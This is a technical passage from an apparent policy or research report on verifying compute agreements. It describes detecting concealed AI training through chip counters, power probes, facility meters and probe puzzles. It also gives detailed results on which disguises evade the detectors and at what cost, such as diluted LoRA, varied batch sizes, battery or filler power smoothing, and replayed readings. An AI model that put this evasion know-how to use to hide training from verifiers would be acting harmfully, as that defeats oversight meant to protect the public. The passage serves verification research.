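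Forgery is a much bigger problem when the operator owns the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the owner could report values that no sensor measured, or record the readings of a permitted job and replay them while the chips train. Improving the detector does not help against this, because the readings it receives describe permitted work.

According to Rahman and Tajdari, their detection rates hold for owners only if the hardware gives three guarantees:

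- The monitor gets its readings by a path that the owner's software can neither alter nor switch off.
- The chip signs the readings with a key built into the hardware and ties each report to a fresh number from the verifier. An old recording would contain the wrong number, so a replay would fail.
- The machine checks the monitoring software when it starts, which stops the owner from substituting a version that labels everything as inference.

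Current chips fall well short of this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, write that the H100 has no sealed logging and that anyone with privileged control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. One possible remedy is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor meant to run code that the machine's owner cannot alter. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks it is unclear whether the security assumptions behind these environments are acceptable. Monfared and colleagues are more pessimistic, listing successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's versions and a cheap one on NVIDIA's. They add that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what its version is meant to withstand. An owner that houses the chips itself is well placed to attempt such attacks.

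Cloud tenants do not control the counters, so the detection rates are better evidence that monitoring would work under a reporting rule that cloud providers enforce than under a treaty between states that own their data centers.

### Probes that trust neither the host nor the chip

Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that a verifier can use when no counter on the chip can be trusted. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer comes late. Each puzzle contains fresh random data, so the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance.

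The researchers built three kinds of puzzle for different parts of the chip. In the first, the chip tries random inputs until a scrambling function gives a result below a set target. With R attempts a second and a probability p of success at each, the average time to a solution is 1/(Rp), and other work on the chip lengthens it by reducing R. The standard deviation of a single solution time is as large as the average, so the researchers recommend adding up at least 20 or so solution times. The average of 20 is still uncertain by about 22 percent. To detect a 10 percent slowdown at two standard deviations, the verifier would need about 400 puzzles.

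The second kind is a long chain of squarings in which each step needs the result of the one before, so its timing is much steadier. The third is a large matrix multiplication, which occupies the same specialized units that do over 90 percent of a language model's arithmetic. The verifier can check the product with little computation by multiplying both sides by random vectors. With five vectors, as in the experiments, a wrong product passes at most one time in 32.

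Their fourth probe tests memory. The verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data and asks at unpredictable moments, on average once a minute, for a calculation that uses it. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room must fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which the verifier can easily detect. An operator who leaves the data in place has less memory for the hidden job, which then runs more slowly. Monfared and colleagues did not measure how large this overhead would be for training.

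The probe also takes memory from permitted work, leaving only 20 of the usual 80 gigabytes on an H100. Serving a model with 70 billion parameters would then take seven chips for the weights alone instead of two, and training it would take at least 56 instead of 14. A probe of this size therefore suits chips that the operator has declared idle far better than chips that are supposed to serve users. The three puzzles need less memory, but running them continuously draws extra power and noticeably slows the permitted work beside them.

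Monfared and colleagues ran their probes beside language models doing inference, although Rahman and Tajdari cite the study as one on detecting training. The probes show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but not what the chip is doing. Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and measured no detection or false-alarm rates. They also considered that an operator might pass the puzzle to another machine. Small rounding differences reveal which model of chip did the calculation, but another chip of the same model would give the same result, so a verifier would still need a reliable count of the operator's chips.

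### More detailed counters and their price

A third option, between these probes and the nine standard counters, is to read far more detailed counters. *Wave*, the code for a 2026 study, hosted by the GitHub account sept-usc, does this with a tool that programmers normally use to find slow spots in their software. It uses the readings to check whether the model answering users could be the size the operator claims. Its tests use claims a quarter above and a quarter below the true size. This is a check on inference, so it does not show whether a chip is training, although it could expose a false statement about which model the chip is serving.

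According to Rahman and Tajdari, this kind of profiling adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so the work takes 13 to 54 times as long. No data center could run that way all the time, but a verifier could use profiling for spot checks. Profiling one thousandth of the work would add 1.2 to 5.3 percent to the total running time. But the profiler also runs on the host, so an owner could tamper with it, as with the ordinary counters, and would know when a check was under way.

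Much of the slowdown comes from the tool. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar et al., 2025) describes circuits that would let the chip collect detailed counter readings itself and compare them with expected values, to detect when someone has interfered with a computation. The slowdown averaged 4.6 percent, ranging from 0.4 to 9.2 percent across the test programs, and the circuits would enlarge the chip by about 0.03 percent. A manufacturer would have to build them into new chips, and the design has not been tested against an operator who disguises training.

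## Mixing training with decoy work, pauses and slower running

An operator can hide training by doing less of it at a time and using the chips for permitted work, or leaving them idle, the rest of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the overhead of four such disguises and how often a detector recognized them. Their readings came from a board probe.

### The arithmetic of cover

If training gets a share f of the chips' time, the run takes 1/f times as long, and the throughput penalty p is 1 − f. The 29-day run on 10,000 chips takes 58 days at f = 0.5 and 289 days at f = 0.1. Decoy inference, pauses and slower running all lengthen the run the same way, but they differ in energy use. To still finish in 29 days, the operator would need 20,000 chips at f = 0.5 or 100,000 at f = 0.1.

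The minimum f depends on how long the operator is willing to wait. At recent rates of progress, Rahman's limit on a run worth starting is about 137 days, so the 29-day run needs an f of at least 0.21 unless the operator adds chips. An agreement that succeeded in slowing progress would give a cheating operator more time to spread out the training. If it raised the limit to two years, f could fall to 0.04.

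Decoy work adds less overhead if customers pay for it. The table uses the earlier formula for net chip time, where v is the value of a decoy hour relative to an ordinary paid hour.

| Training's share of chip time | Length of the 29-day run | Net chip time, worthless decoys | v = 0.6 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5 | 58 days | 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| f = 0.1 | 289 days | 10 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Paying customers reduce the bill but not the delay. To avoid the delay as well, a company would have to spread the training run over 100,000 chips that mostly serve users. Each chip would have to hold part of the training state in memory alongside the model it serves, or lose time swapping the two. Few companies have that much paid inference, but the largest may. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to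 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Those totals do not separate inference from training, so they give only a rough idea of how much chip time customers pay for.

Some chip time costs almost nothing extra to use for training, because companies size their serving fleets for peak traffic and leave chips idle at other hours. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes software, designed for efficiency rather than concealment, that fits LoRA fine-tuning into these gaps while users still get their answers on time. On a recorded load from the software company Nutanix, it fine-tuned 39 percent faster than a setup built from standard serving and training programs, with no extra hardware. Honest operators therefore have a commercial reason to mix training with inference, so a verifier cannot treat the mixture itself as a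 sign of cheating.

Rahman and Tajdari judge such disguises uneconomic at frontier scale. This is convincing for a tenant who rents ten chips to get the work of one, but much less convincing for an operator who can sell the decoy work or needs to give up only half of the chips' time.

### Four disguises on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and made five-second recordings at about ten million readings a second. The probe registers rapid changes in current but not its steady level, so a verifier could not use it to measure total energy use.

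The researchers recorded 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, during inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA and fine-tuning with gradient accumulation. They made ten recordings of each combination of model and workload, or 680 in total. Another 250 recordings, from 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, Fourier transforms and idling, brought the number of undisguised recordings to 930. The researchers then trained every model ten times under each of the four disguises, producing 680 disguised recordings.

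Their detector is a two-stage random forest like the one for on-chip counters. It uses 30 numbers per recording, most of which describe how much of the signal is in fast or slow fluctuations. It was 97 percent accurate on undisguised work by models that were not among its examples, whereas calling everything training would have been right 55 percent of the time. It still reached about 95 percent with 1/256 as many readings per second, so a verifier might be able to use much cheaper recording equipment.

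| Class of disguise | Throughput penalty | Detector trained only on honest work | Hardened detector, unseen-method test |
|---|---|---|---|
| split optimizer update | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| throttling | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| dilution with decoy inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| diluted LoRA | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| diluted LoRA, with an added detection rule | 34–69% | 90–100% | 98–100% |

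Unfamiliar disguises were a bigger obstacle for Gargiulo and Kulp's detector than unfamiliar models. To make it harder to evade, they added three of the four disguises to its training examples and tested it on the fourth. When they instead trained it on all four disguises but held back some of the models for testing, it caught 86 to 100 percent of diluted LoRA, even without the added rule.

The detection ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals for the average over all 17 models, so the rate for a single model may lie outside them. The penalty ranges run from the lowest to the highest penalty among just four models, which can differ a lot. Diluted LoRA reduced the speed of the 4-billion-parameter model by 69.3 percent but that of the 21-billion-parameter model by only 33.8 percent. Splitting the optimizer update slowed them by 55.8 and 28.1 percent, respectively. Throttling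 slowed all four models by about 40 percent.

The largest model had the lowest overhead in three of the four classes. Its size may not be the reason, because unlike the other three, it uses only part of its parameters for each token, and it ran with smaller batches. Still, these figures don't justify assuming that a frontier model would have at least as much overhead as a small one.

Higher overhead did not reliably improve concealment. Splitting the optimizer update reduced speed by up to 56 percent, yet even a detector trained without disguised examples caught it every time. Diluted LoRA was the only class that often escaped the hardened detector. The same was true in the hardest on-chip test, where it was detected 43 percent of the time.

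The test of plain dilution was also fairly mild. A penalty of about 50 percent means that training kept roughly half its normal speed, or f = 0.5. Gargiulo and Kulp report no results near f = 0.1, where training would take five times as long as at f = 0.5 but each recording would contain far less of it. The detection rate of 99 to 100 percent may not hold there.

### Why the optimizer update remains visible

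The chip's current fluctuates at a fairly even strength during the forward and backward passes. The fluctuations become weaker during the optimizer update, which is limited by memory speed, and slow fluctuations make up a larger share of them. Inference has no optimizer update, so a quiet interval like this is evidence of training. Decoy work can make these intervals rarer, but every weight update still produces one.

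LoRA shortens the interval because it updates so few parameters. In the diluted version, the interval filled only about one percent of a five-second recording, or about 50 milliseconds. The forest's 30 numbers each summarize the whole recording, which averages out such a short event.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each recording for a single brief dip. The rule changes the forest's label from inference to training if the recording contains a deep dip made up mainly of slow fluctuations. Requiring slow fluctuations excludes moments when the chip is merely idle, which have a different mix of frequencies. With this rule, the hardened detector's rate for diluted LoRA rose from between 48 and 88 percent to at least 98 percent.

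That improvement also increased false alarms. The researchers set the rule's threshold so that it caused no new false alarms on the recordings used to choose it, but on held-out honest recordings it raised the hardened detector's false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows, so this would add about 430 false alarms per chip per day if the verifier acted on every window.

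The 98 percent is also not a full test against an unseen disguise, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing which disguise had escaped and why, although the threshold comes from honest recordings alone. For a new disguise of similar quality, the better guide is the 48 to 88 percent that the detector achieved before anyone had studied its failures.

A detected update does not prove that a model learned anything. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a program can run the update and discard the result, which leaves the same trace. The alarm gives inspectors a reason to investigate, but they need other evidence to establish a violation.

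### What LoRA cannot do

The disguise that best evaded the random forest classifier uses LoRA, which restricts what the operator can train. A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to W the product BA of two thin matrices, where B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 16, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, and the total change to W can act in at most 16 independent directions, whereas full training can use all 4,096.

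The restriction matters most when there is a lot to learn. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on Python code. After 20 billion tokens, their best LoRA version solved 22.4 percent of the problems in a programming test. Full fine-tuning solved 21.8 percent after 4 billion tokens and 26.3 percent after 20 billion. In mathematics, LoRA never matched full fine-tuning's result after 4 billion tokens. Raising r helped but did not close the gap. Full fine-tuning made changes with a rank (number of independent directions) 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA setup.

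Needing 20 billion tokens instead of 4 billion is a learning cost of about 400 percent, which the throughput penalty leaves out. If it applied together with the penalties for diluted LoRA, the disguised run would take between 7.6 and 16 times as long as honest full training, so the 29-day run would take 218 to 471 days. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments on different models and measures the learning cost by a test score, when it should use the loss. Still, it suggests that a penalty of 34 to 69 percent greatly understates how much this disguise would slow an operator with a lot of new material to teach.

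Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA had the compensating advantage of better preserving what the model already knew. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes this. In its experiments, the researchers could always find a fully fine-tuned version that both learned more and forgot less than LoRA, as long as they also tried smaller adjustments per step.

LoRA can replace full fine-tuning for smaller jobs. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. It performed worse once the data exceeded what the added parameters could store, and in some cases it handled large batches less well, which big clusters need to run efficiently.

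LoRA also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even with r = 1. The researchers attribute this to how little information reinforcement learning provides. If each attempt at a problem yields about one bit (success or failure), 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA addition to an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to hold that information.

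LoRA's limits therefore help a verifier most with a ban on training large new models. They help less with the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues where it limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. With LoRA, a 70-billion-parameter model would reach that limit after about 360 billion tokens. That is 18 times the amount of ordinary text at which Biderman and colleagues measured a clear gap, so LoRA would probably be a poor substitute for full fine-tuning on such text, though it might be a good one for reinforcement learning.

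Training a model from scratch with LoRA is even harder, but it may be possible. One method, ReLoRA, trains a small addition, merges it into the weights and starts again with a new one, so the total change can exceed the limit on each stage. *Investigating ReLoRA* (2025) found that this did worse than ordinary training in models of 11 and 66 million parameters, and that the gap was wider in the larger model. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared several related methods and found that none fully reproduced the internal structure of ordinarily trained weights, though that does not show how well the models perform. However, the review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a method that matched ordinary training for a model with a billion parameters while using less memory and time. Verifiers should not assume that LoRA will remain weak at large-scale training, because the methods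 may improve.

### From one chip to a frontier run

Gargiulo and Kulp list their use of a single H200 as the first limitation of their study. Detectors that use on-chip counters have worked on chip models they were not trained on, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown this for detectors that use a board probe.

The models were also small. Thinking Machines put today's leading models at more than a trillion parameters, nearly 50 times the size of the largest model in this test. The difference matters because a large cluster usually divides the optimizer update among its chips. If 2,000 chips shared the update of a 70-billion-parameter model equally, each would handle 35 million parameters, whereas the single chip in full fine-tuning handled billions. That could make the quiet interval on each chip far shorter. However, the pauses for exchanging gradients might give the detector another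 signal.

Using fine-tuning instead of pretraining (the initial training of a new model) is probably a smaller problem for the detection rates, because the chip does the same arithmetic for forward passes, backward passes and updates in both. It is a bigger problem for the overhead of diluted LoRA, because LoRA comes much closer to full training in small fine-tuning jobs than in pretraining.

Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimizer update. In the earlier example of a run on 2,000 H100s, a step lasted about two seconds. At f = 0.1, an update would occur every 20 seconds on average, so only about a quarter of five-second windows would contain one. The published rates would apply to those windows at most.

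The most practical weakness is that the recordings of permitted inference contain only forward passes over short texts. They leave out generating answers token by token, which takes up much of a real service's time. Memory speed limits generation, as it does the optimizer update, so generation could plausibly either trigger the added rule or mask the dip that the rule is meant to find.

Kimpson provides a partial test, also on an H200. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's forests from their published recordings and applied them to new recordings, which included both prompt reading and token generation. In the hardest case, training and inference shared the chip about equally and neither paused for the other. The forest trained only on honest work missed this run completely. The hardened forest caught all of it and raised no alarms on token generation, but it also labelled every window of permitted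 prompt reading as training. The two studies used different sampling and filtering, and the rebuilt forests were somewhat less accurate than the originals, so these differences may account for part of the failure. Even so, a detector that flags all prompt reading is unusable on an AI service, which reads prompts all day.

Kimpson's alternative fits a detector only to the work the operator has declared and flags anything unlike it, so it needs no examples of disguises. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows in every class of disguise tested, including the run that the honest-only forest had missed. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared inference. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the typical delay before an alarm was three seconds.

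These results come from one model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not include diluted LoRA. The method also requires a recording of every kind of work the operator declares. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prompt reading. It is more dangerous if the operator trains while the verifier is making the recordings, because the monitor can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

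## Changing batch size and the timing of training steps

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues developed a detector for facility meters, tested it on simulated power readings, and estimated what an operator would have to give up to evade it.

### Why a building's power rises and falls with training

In synchronized training, the power of all the chips drops together at every step while they exchange gradients, because none can start the next step until the exchange finishes. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at about 80 percent for an H100 and estimates that the power draw of a job on 50,000 H100s might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

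Power fluctuates once per step, so a one-second step gives a frequency of 1 hertz (one cycle per second), and the two-second step in the earlier 2,000-chip example gives 0.5 hertz. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA recorded a large job on H100 servers and found most of the fluctuation between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). Inference has no such shared pause, and Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not produce similar patterns.

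Such a rhythm can be visible from outside the building. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the American utility Dominion Energy traced swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line to the normal cycle of a 100-megawatt data center, after first suspecting an unstable grid. Over about a year, the main frequency was most commonly 0.2 hertz, but it was 0.7 hertz for one summer and later 0.4. The engineers did not establish what the data center was computing, so this is evidence that a facility's rhythm is measurable and changes, but not that the detector would have found training there.

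The time each step takes also drifts within a single run. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole cluster for anything from seconds to hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency then misses the signal.

### How the tracker works

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed their method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also look for a faint tone whose frequency changes. The tracker processes five minutes of meter readings at a time.

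It first subtracts the average power and cuts the rest into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. For every frame, it computes how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then divides each value by the frame's median and takes the natural logarithm. The result, called the contrast, is 0 for a frequency of typical strength and 1 for one about 2.7 times as strong. The division keeps a general rise or fall in the building's power from looking like a signal.

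The tracker then chooses one frequency in each frame, which gives a path through the five minutes. Moving the path to a neighbouring frequency between two frames costs one unit of contrast. The score V is that of the best possible path:

V = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of frames

A training run keeps producing high contrast at nearly the same frequency, so a path can follow it with only an occasional penalty for changing frequency. Noise also produces a strong frequency in every frame, but these frequencies are scattered, and the penalties for jumping between them would cancel most of the contrast gained. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all. It goes through the frames in order and keeps only the best path that ends at each frequency.

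The tracker reports training if V exceeds a threshold of about 0.91. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that one percent of simulated windows without a large training run would exceed it. A typical inference example scored 0.73.

The tracker detected every undisguised training run whose step frequency drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 percent of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 hertz. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs, but only 59 percent of runs with a drift of 0.1 hertz and 23 percent with a drift of 0.4 hertz.

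### The meter it needs

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A reading averaged over a full second covers one whole cycle of a 1-hertz rhythm, so the high and low phases cancel. Detection fell to 32 percent with one-second averaging and to 33 percent with only one reading a second.

Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast fluctuations before sampling. With a sharp filter, the verifier would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole frequency range. Equipment in the building can also reduce detection, which fell to between 45 and 63 percent when the simulated power supply suppressed nearly all fluctuation in a band near the middle of the range.

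These requirements are modest, but a data center's own monitoring may not meet them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a system that reads critical electrical equipment every three seconds at best. Grid instruments are fast enough. Dominion's instruments reported readings 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from PNNL, an American national laboratory, finds this type of instrument highly effective for slow oscillations. A verifier might therefore get usable readings from the utility, at least for a data center with its own grid connection.

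### Eight ways to change the schedule

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight classes of disguise at various strengths, making 46 cases with 200 five-minute windows each. The tracker caught at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of the 46 cases. They measured how much time four of the classes added on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip.

| Class of disguise | Most windows hidden | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
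| irregular pauses between steps | 24% | 159% more time |
| deliberate drift of the cadence | 3% | 356% more time in one case |
| varying the work per step | 55% | no extra time, 267% more tokens |
| varying the work per step, second form | 73% | 93% more tokens, no extra time expected |
| shifting the boundaries between steps | 0% | not measured |
| moving the cadence within the searched range | 0% | not measured |
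| softening the change between high and low power | 0% | not measured |
| using extra power during the pauses | 0% | upper limits only |
| running other work beside the main run | 0% | not measured |

The second form of work variation was a separate test, outside the 46 cases.

Irregular pauses add a lot of training time and hide little from the tracker. A pause can only lengthen a step, so the operator can make some steps short relative to the average only by slowing down all the others. Pauses that added 159 percent to the training time would stretch the 29-day run to 75 days, and the tracker would still catch 76 percent of windows. More irregular pauses added 375 percent and hid only 12 percent of windows.

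Kimpson and colleagues got a perfect result with other work beside the main run, even when the main run was as little as a fifth of the AI load. However, the other work consisted of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. An operator using decoy work would more likely run inference, which produces much more irregular noise across the range, so the result may not hold in that case.

Varying the work per step is the only class of disguise that hid more than a quarter of windows, and it does not slow the chips. Better software would help the verifier only a little. A detector can add up the evidence from all paths, weighted by plausibility, instead of scoring only the best one. This raised detection from 45 to 61 percent for the first form and from 28 to 36 percent for the second. Watching for longer helps more, since even the second form escaped detection in only 13 percent of runs over a whole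 day.

### Why uneven batches need more training data

An operator can make the timing of training steps less regular by varying the number of micro-batches accumulated in each step. The chips stay busy and process as many tokens per second as before, but the model learns less from each token.

The reason is that a gradient computed from a small sample of text is only a rough estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. More text improves the estimate, with diminishing returns. In the formula Kimpson and colleagues take from McCandlish and colleagues, a step on a batch of size B achieves this fraction of the progress that a perfect gradient would allow:

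B / (B + B_noise)

The noise scale B_noise, called B₀ in the earlier example, is the batch size at which a step makes half of that progress. Dividing the progress per step by B gives the earlier formula for progress per token, so the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss is proportional to B + B_noise.

Suppose an operator raises a constant batch size from 8 to 24 micro-batches, and the noise scale is 14 micro-batches. Each step used to make 8/22, or 36 percent, of the progress of a perfect step, and now makes 24/38, or 63 percent. Each step therefore makes 1.74 times the progress but uses three times the tokens, so the operator needs 38/22 = 1.73 times as many tokens in total, a learning overhead of 73 percent.

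Uneven batch sizes increase the number of tokens needed for training, even if the average batch size stays the same. If steps alternated between 2 and 14 micro-batches, the average would still be 8, but the average progress per step would fall from 36 to 31 percent of a perfect step. The operator would need about 16 percent more tokens, because the large steps waste more text than the small ones save.

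Kimpson and colleagues checked the predicted learning overhead by training their 30-million-parameter model on the same micro-batches in the same order as an undisguised run, changing only how many went into each step. They measured a noise scale of about 14 micro-batches. The first form of work variation raised the average batch from 8 to 25 micro-batches. The formula predicts a learning overhead of 163 percent for that change, but they measured 267 percent.

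The second form keeps the average batch size at 8. Kimpson and colleagues measured a learning overhead of 93 percent for it. They give no prediction, but applying the same formula to their schedule gives only about 24 percent. The formula assumes that the operator picks the best learning rate (how far the weights move in a step) for each batch size, which they did not do in the experiment. Tuning the optimizer as a whole reduced the overhead to 81 percent, while adjusting the learning rate at every step by a simple rule raised it to 116 percent.

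It is unclear how much of the remaining gap a skilled operator could close. If the overhead fell to 24 percent, the 29-day run would take 36 days instead of 56. Kimpson and colleagues did not try to tune the first form.

The overhead also depends on the noise scale, which may be very different in a frontier run. At a noise scale of 128 micro-batches, tripling the batch from 8 to 24 would need only 12 percent more tokens, rather than 73 percent. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish et al., 2018) found that the largest useful batch ranged from 20 examples to over 10 million across tasks, and that the noise scale can change considerably during a run. An operator whose normal batch is far below the noise scale would need few extra tokens for this disguise. But operators in a hurry tend to use large batches, which increases the overhead.

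### Smoothing power for the grid

Utilities also have reason to want the rhythm removed, because large power swings at the wrong frequency can damage generator shafts by making them vibrate. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that Southern Company, an American utility, limits a facility's power fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 hertz to 10 megawatts. An honest operator may therefore have to smooth its power, so a verifier cannot treat smoothing as evidence of cheating.

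Software can fill the dips with useless calculations. Choukse and colleagues reduced the performance loss from this to under 5 percent, although the method also used many CPU cores. The operators of the 100-megawatt cluster ran filler continuously, had it scale back when it interfered with training, and report a loss of under 3 percent. At those rates, the 29-day run would take at most about a day and a half longer.

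Newer NVIDIA chips can also keep their power draw above a chosen floor. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90 percent of the chip's rated power and found that it raised energy use by 10.5 percent. They considered the feature's limited lifespan reasonable for a chip that serves about five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the lifespan less favorably, putting it at one to two years depending on use. One to two years is still long enough for most training runs.

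Batteries waste much less energy than software filler, because they charge during the dips and discharge when the chips work hardest. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) calls storage inside the rack technically mature for fluctuations lasting from milliseconds to seconds, which covers most training steps. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype for about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. They estimate this would add less than 1.25 percent to the price of a current rack and the batteries would last about 10 to 60 years. In a test on a small server, the prototype used 19 percent less energy than software filler. By their figures, 10,000 H100s would draw about 7 megawatts, so smoothing their power draw would cost about $2.5 million.

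| Method | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| software filler | Choukse and colleagues, real chips | under 5% of performance |
| software filler | *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, large cluster | under 3% of performance |
| power floor on the chip | Choukse and colleagues, simulation | 10.5% more energy |
| batteries in the rack | Jensen and colleagues, 10-kilowatt prototype | $0.35 per watt |

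All of these add far less overhead than an 81 or 93 percent loss in learning. If any of them evades the tracker, Kimpson and colleagues' conclusion that hiding training requires high overhead does not hold for an operator who uses it.

The evidence on that point conflicts. In the simulation, using extra power during the pauses never hid a window. The operators of the 100-megawatt cluster write that their filler completely removed the pulses from the cluster's power record. Both could be true, because a tracker that adds up evidence over five minutes may still detect a pulse too small to notice on a chart. Nobody has tried the tracker on a real smoothed cluster.

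Batteries installed only to satisfy a utility may also leave a detectable signal. The prototype would shrink a 1-hertz fluctuation about 63-fold, from 28 megawatts to about 0.45. The tracker compares frequencies, so shrinking them all together has little effect on it until noise from the meter or other equipment hides the signal. An operator who wanted to hide training could install more storage than the utility requires. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough storage would erase the signal, but they did not model that case.

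The verifier can best counter batteries by putting a meter between them and the chips, where the power still fluctuates. A meter on the batteries themselves would also work, because they must charge and discharge in time with the training steps. If the batteries are inside the racks, the verifier needs many more meters.

Neither position helps against filler or a power floor, because both smooth the power draw on the chip itself. The verifier would then have to rely on board probes or the energy record. Nearly constant high power day and night is unusual for an inference service, because users' demand rises and falls.

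### Permitted work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects any regular rhythm, whatever its cause. To test how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues built three more elaborate classifiers, two of which combined the tracker's score with six or seven other measures. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly in simulation. The researchers then tested them on five loads that involved no training, including a non-AI program with a regular cycle, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and an oscillating power controller. Every classifier labelled at least 97 percent of each load's windows as training.

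Real data centers contain such loads. Servers that only read prompts can fall into a regular cycle when demand is constant, as can large batches of inference with no user waiting. Kimpson and colleagues also measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz in a single A100, caused by its power management. This is less of a problem for detecting training in a large cluster, because the chips' controllers are not synchronized. Across 10,000 chips, their combined oscillation would be about 100 times that of one chip, while a synchronized training signal would be 10,000 times that of one chip.

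Scientific computing is a bigger problem because the tracker cannot distinguish the rhythm of a synchronized simulation from that of training. A facility meter is therefore much more useful when the operator has declared inference than when it has declared climate modelling.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that the verifier keep a list of each facility's known harmless rhythms and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with noise from their instruments. But an operator who knows the list could hide training by timing its steps to match a listed rhythm. The list would also soon be out of date, since Dominion's measurements show that the data center's rhythm changed several times in a year.

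### How far to trust the simulation

The simulated training power follows a model that Ko and Zhu built to study effects on the grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They based its frequency of 0.5 to 1.5 hertz and its average power drop of 30 percent during gradient exchange on published measurements, because no data from the newest facilities were public. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that almost all simulation studies of such oscillations similarly use artificial power profiles or ones derived from computing records.

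Some of the assumptions make detection harder for the tracker. The assumed 30 percent drop is much smaller than the 80 percent drop that Jensen and colleagues report for an H100, and deeper drops are easier to detect. Kimpson and colleagues also deliberately made their simulated inference noisy by treating the whole service as one unit. In a real service, the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel out. However, they have not compared their inference model with measurements, so the one percent false-alarm rate may not hold in a real building. A verifier would have to set the threshold again using readings taken when it knows that nobody is training.

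The assumed frequency range is the assumption most likely to favour the tracker, which cannot directly detect the cadence of steps longer than about 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers steps of one to ten seconds, and the most common rhythm at Dominion's data center, 0.2 hertz, would correspond to five-second steps. Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator who slowed its cadence to escape detection would need larger batches, which would make the model learn less efficiently. That argument does not apply to an operator whose steps are already that long without any attempt at disguise.

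A slow rhythm with abrupt changes in power also produces weaker signals at multiples of its frequency, and the tracker might detect one of those. The verifier could also search lower frequencies, but it would need longer frames, because a 16-second frame contains fewer than two ten-second steps. Longer frames would make the tracker slower to follow a drifting cadence.

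## Padding communication between chips and between sites

When chips pause to exchange gradients during training, a facility meter registers the pauses and a network tap registers the traffic. An operator could try to disguise this traffic by padding it with meaningless data, so that its volume and timing no longer indicate training. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much padding slows an AI cluster or how often a monitor still detects training despite it. Any estimate has to start from how much data the chips send and how much spare capacity their links have.

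### How much training and inference send

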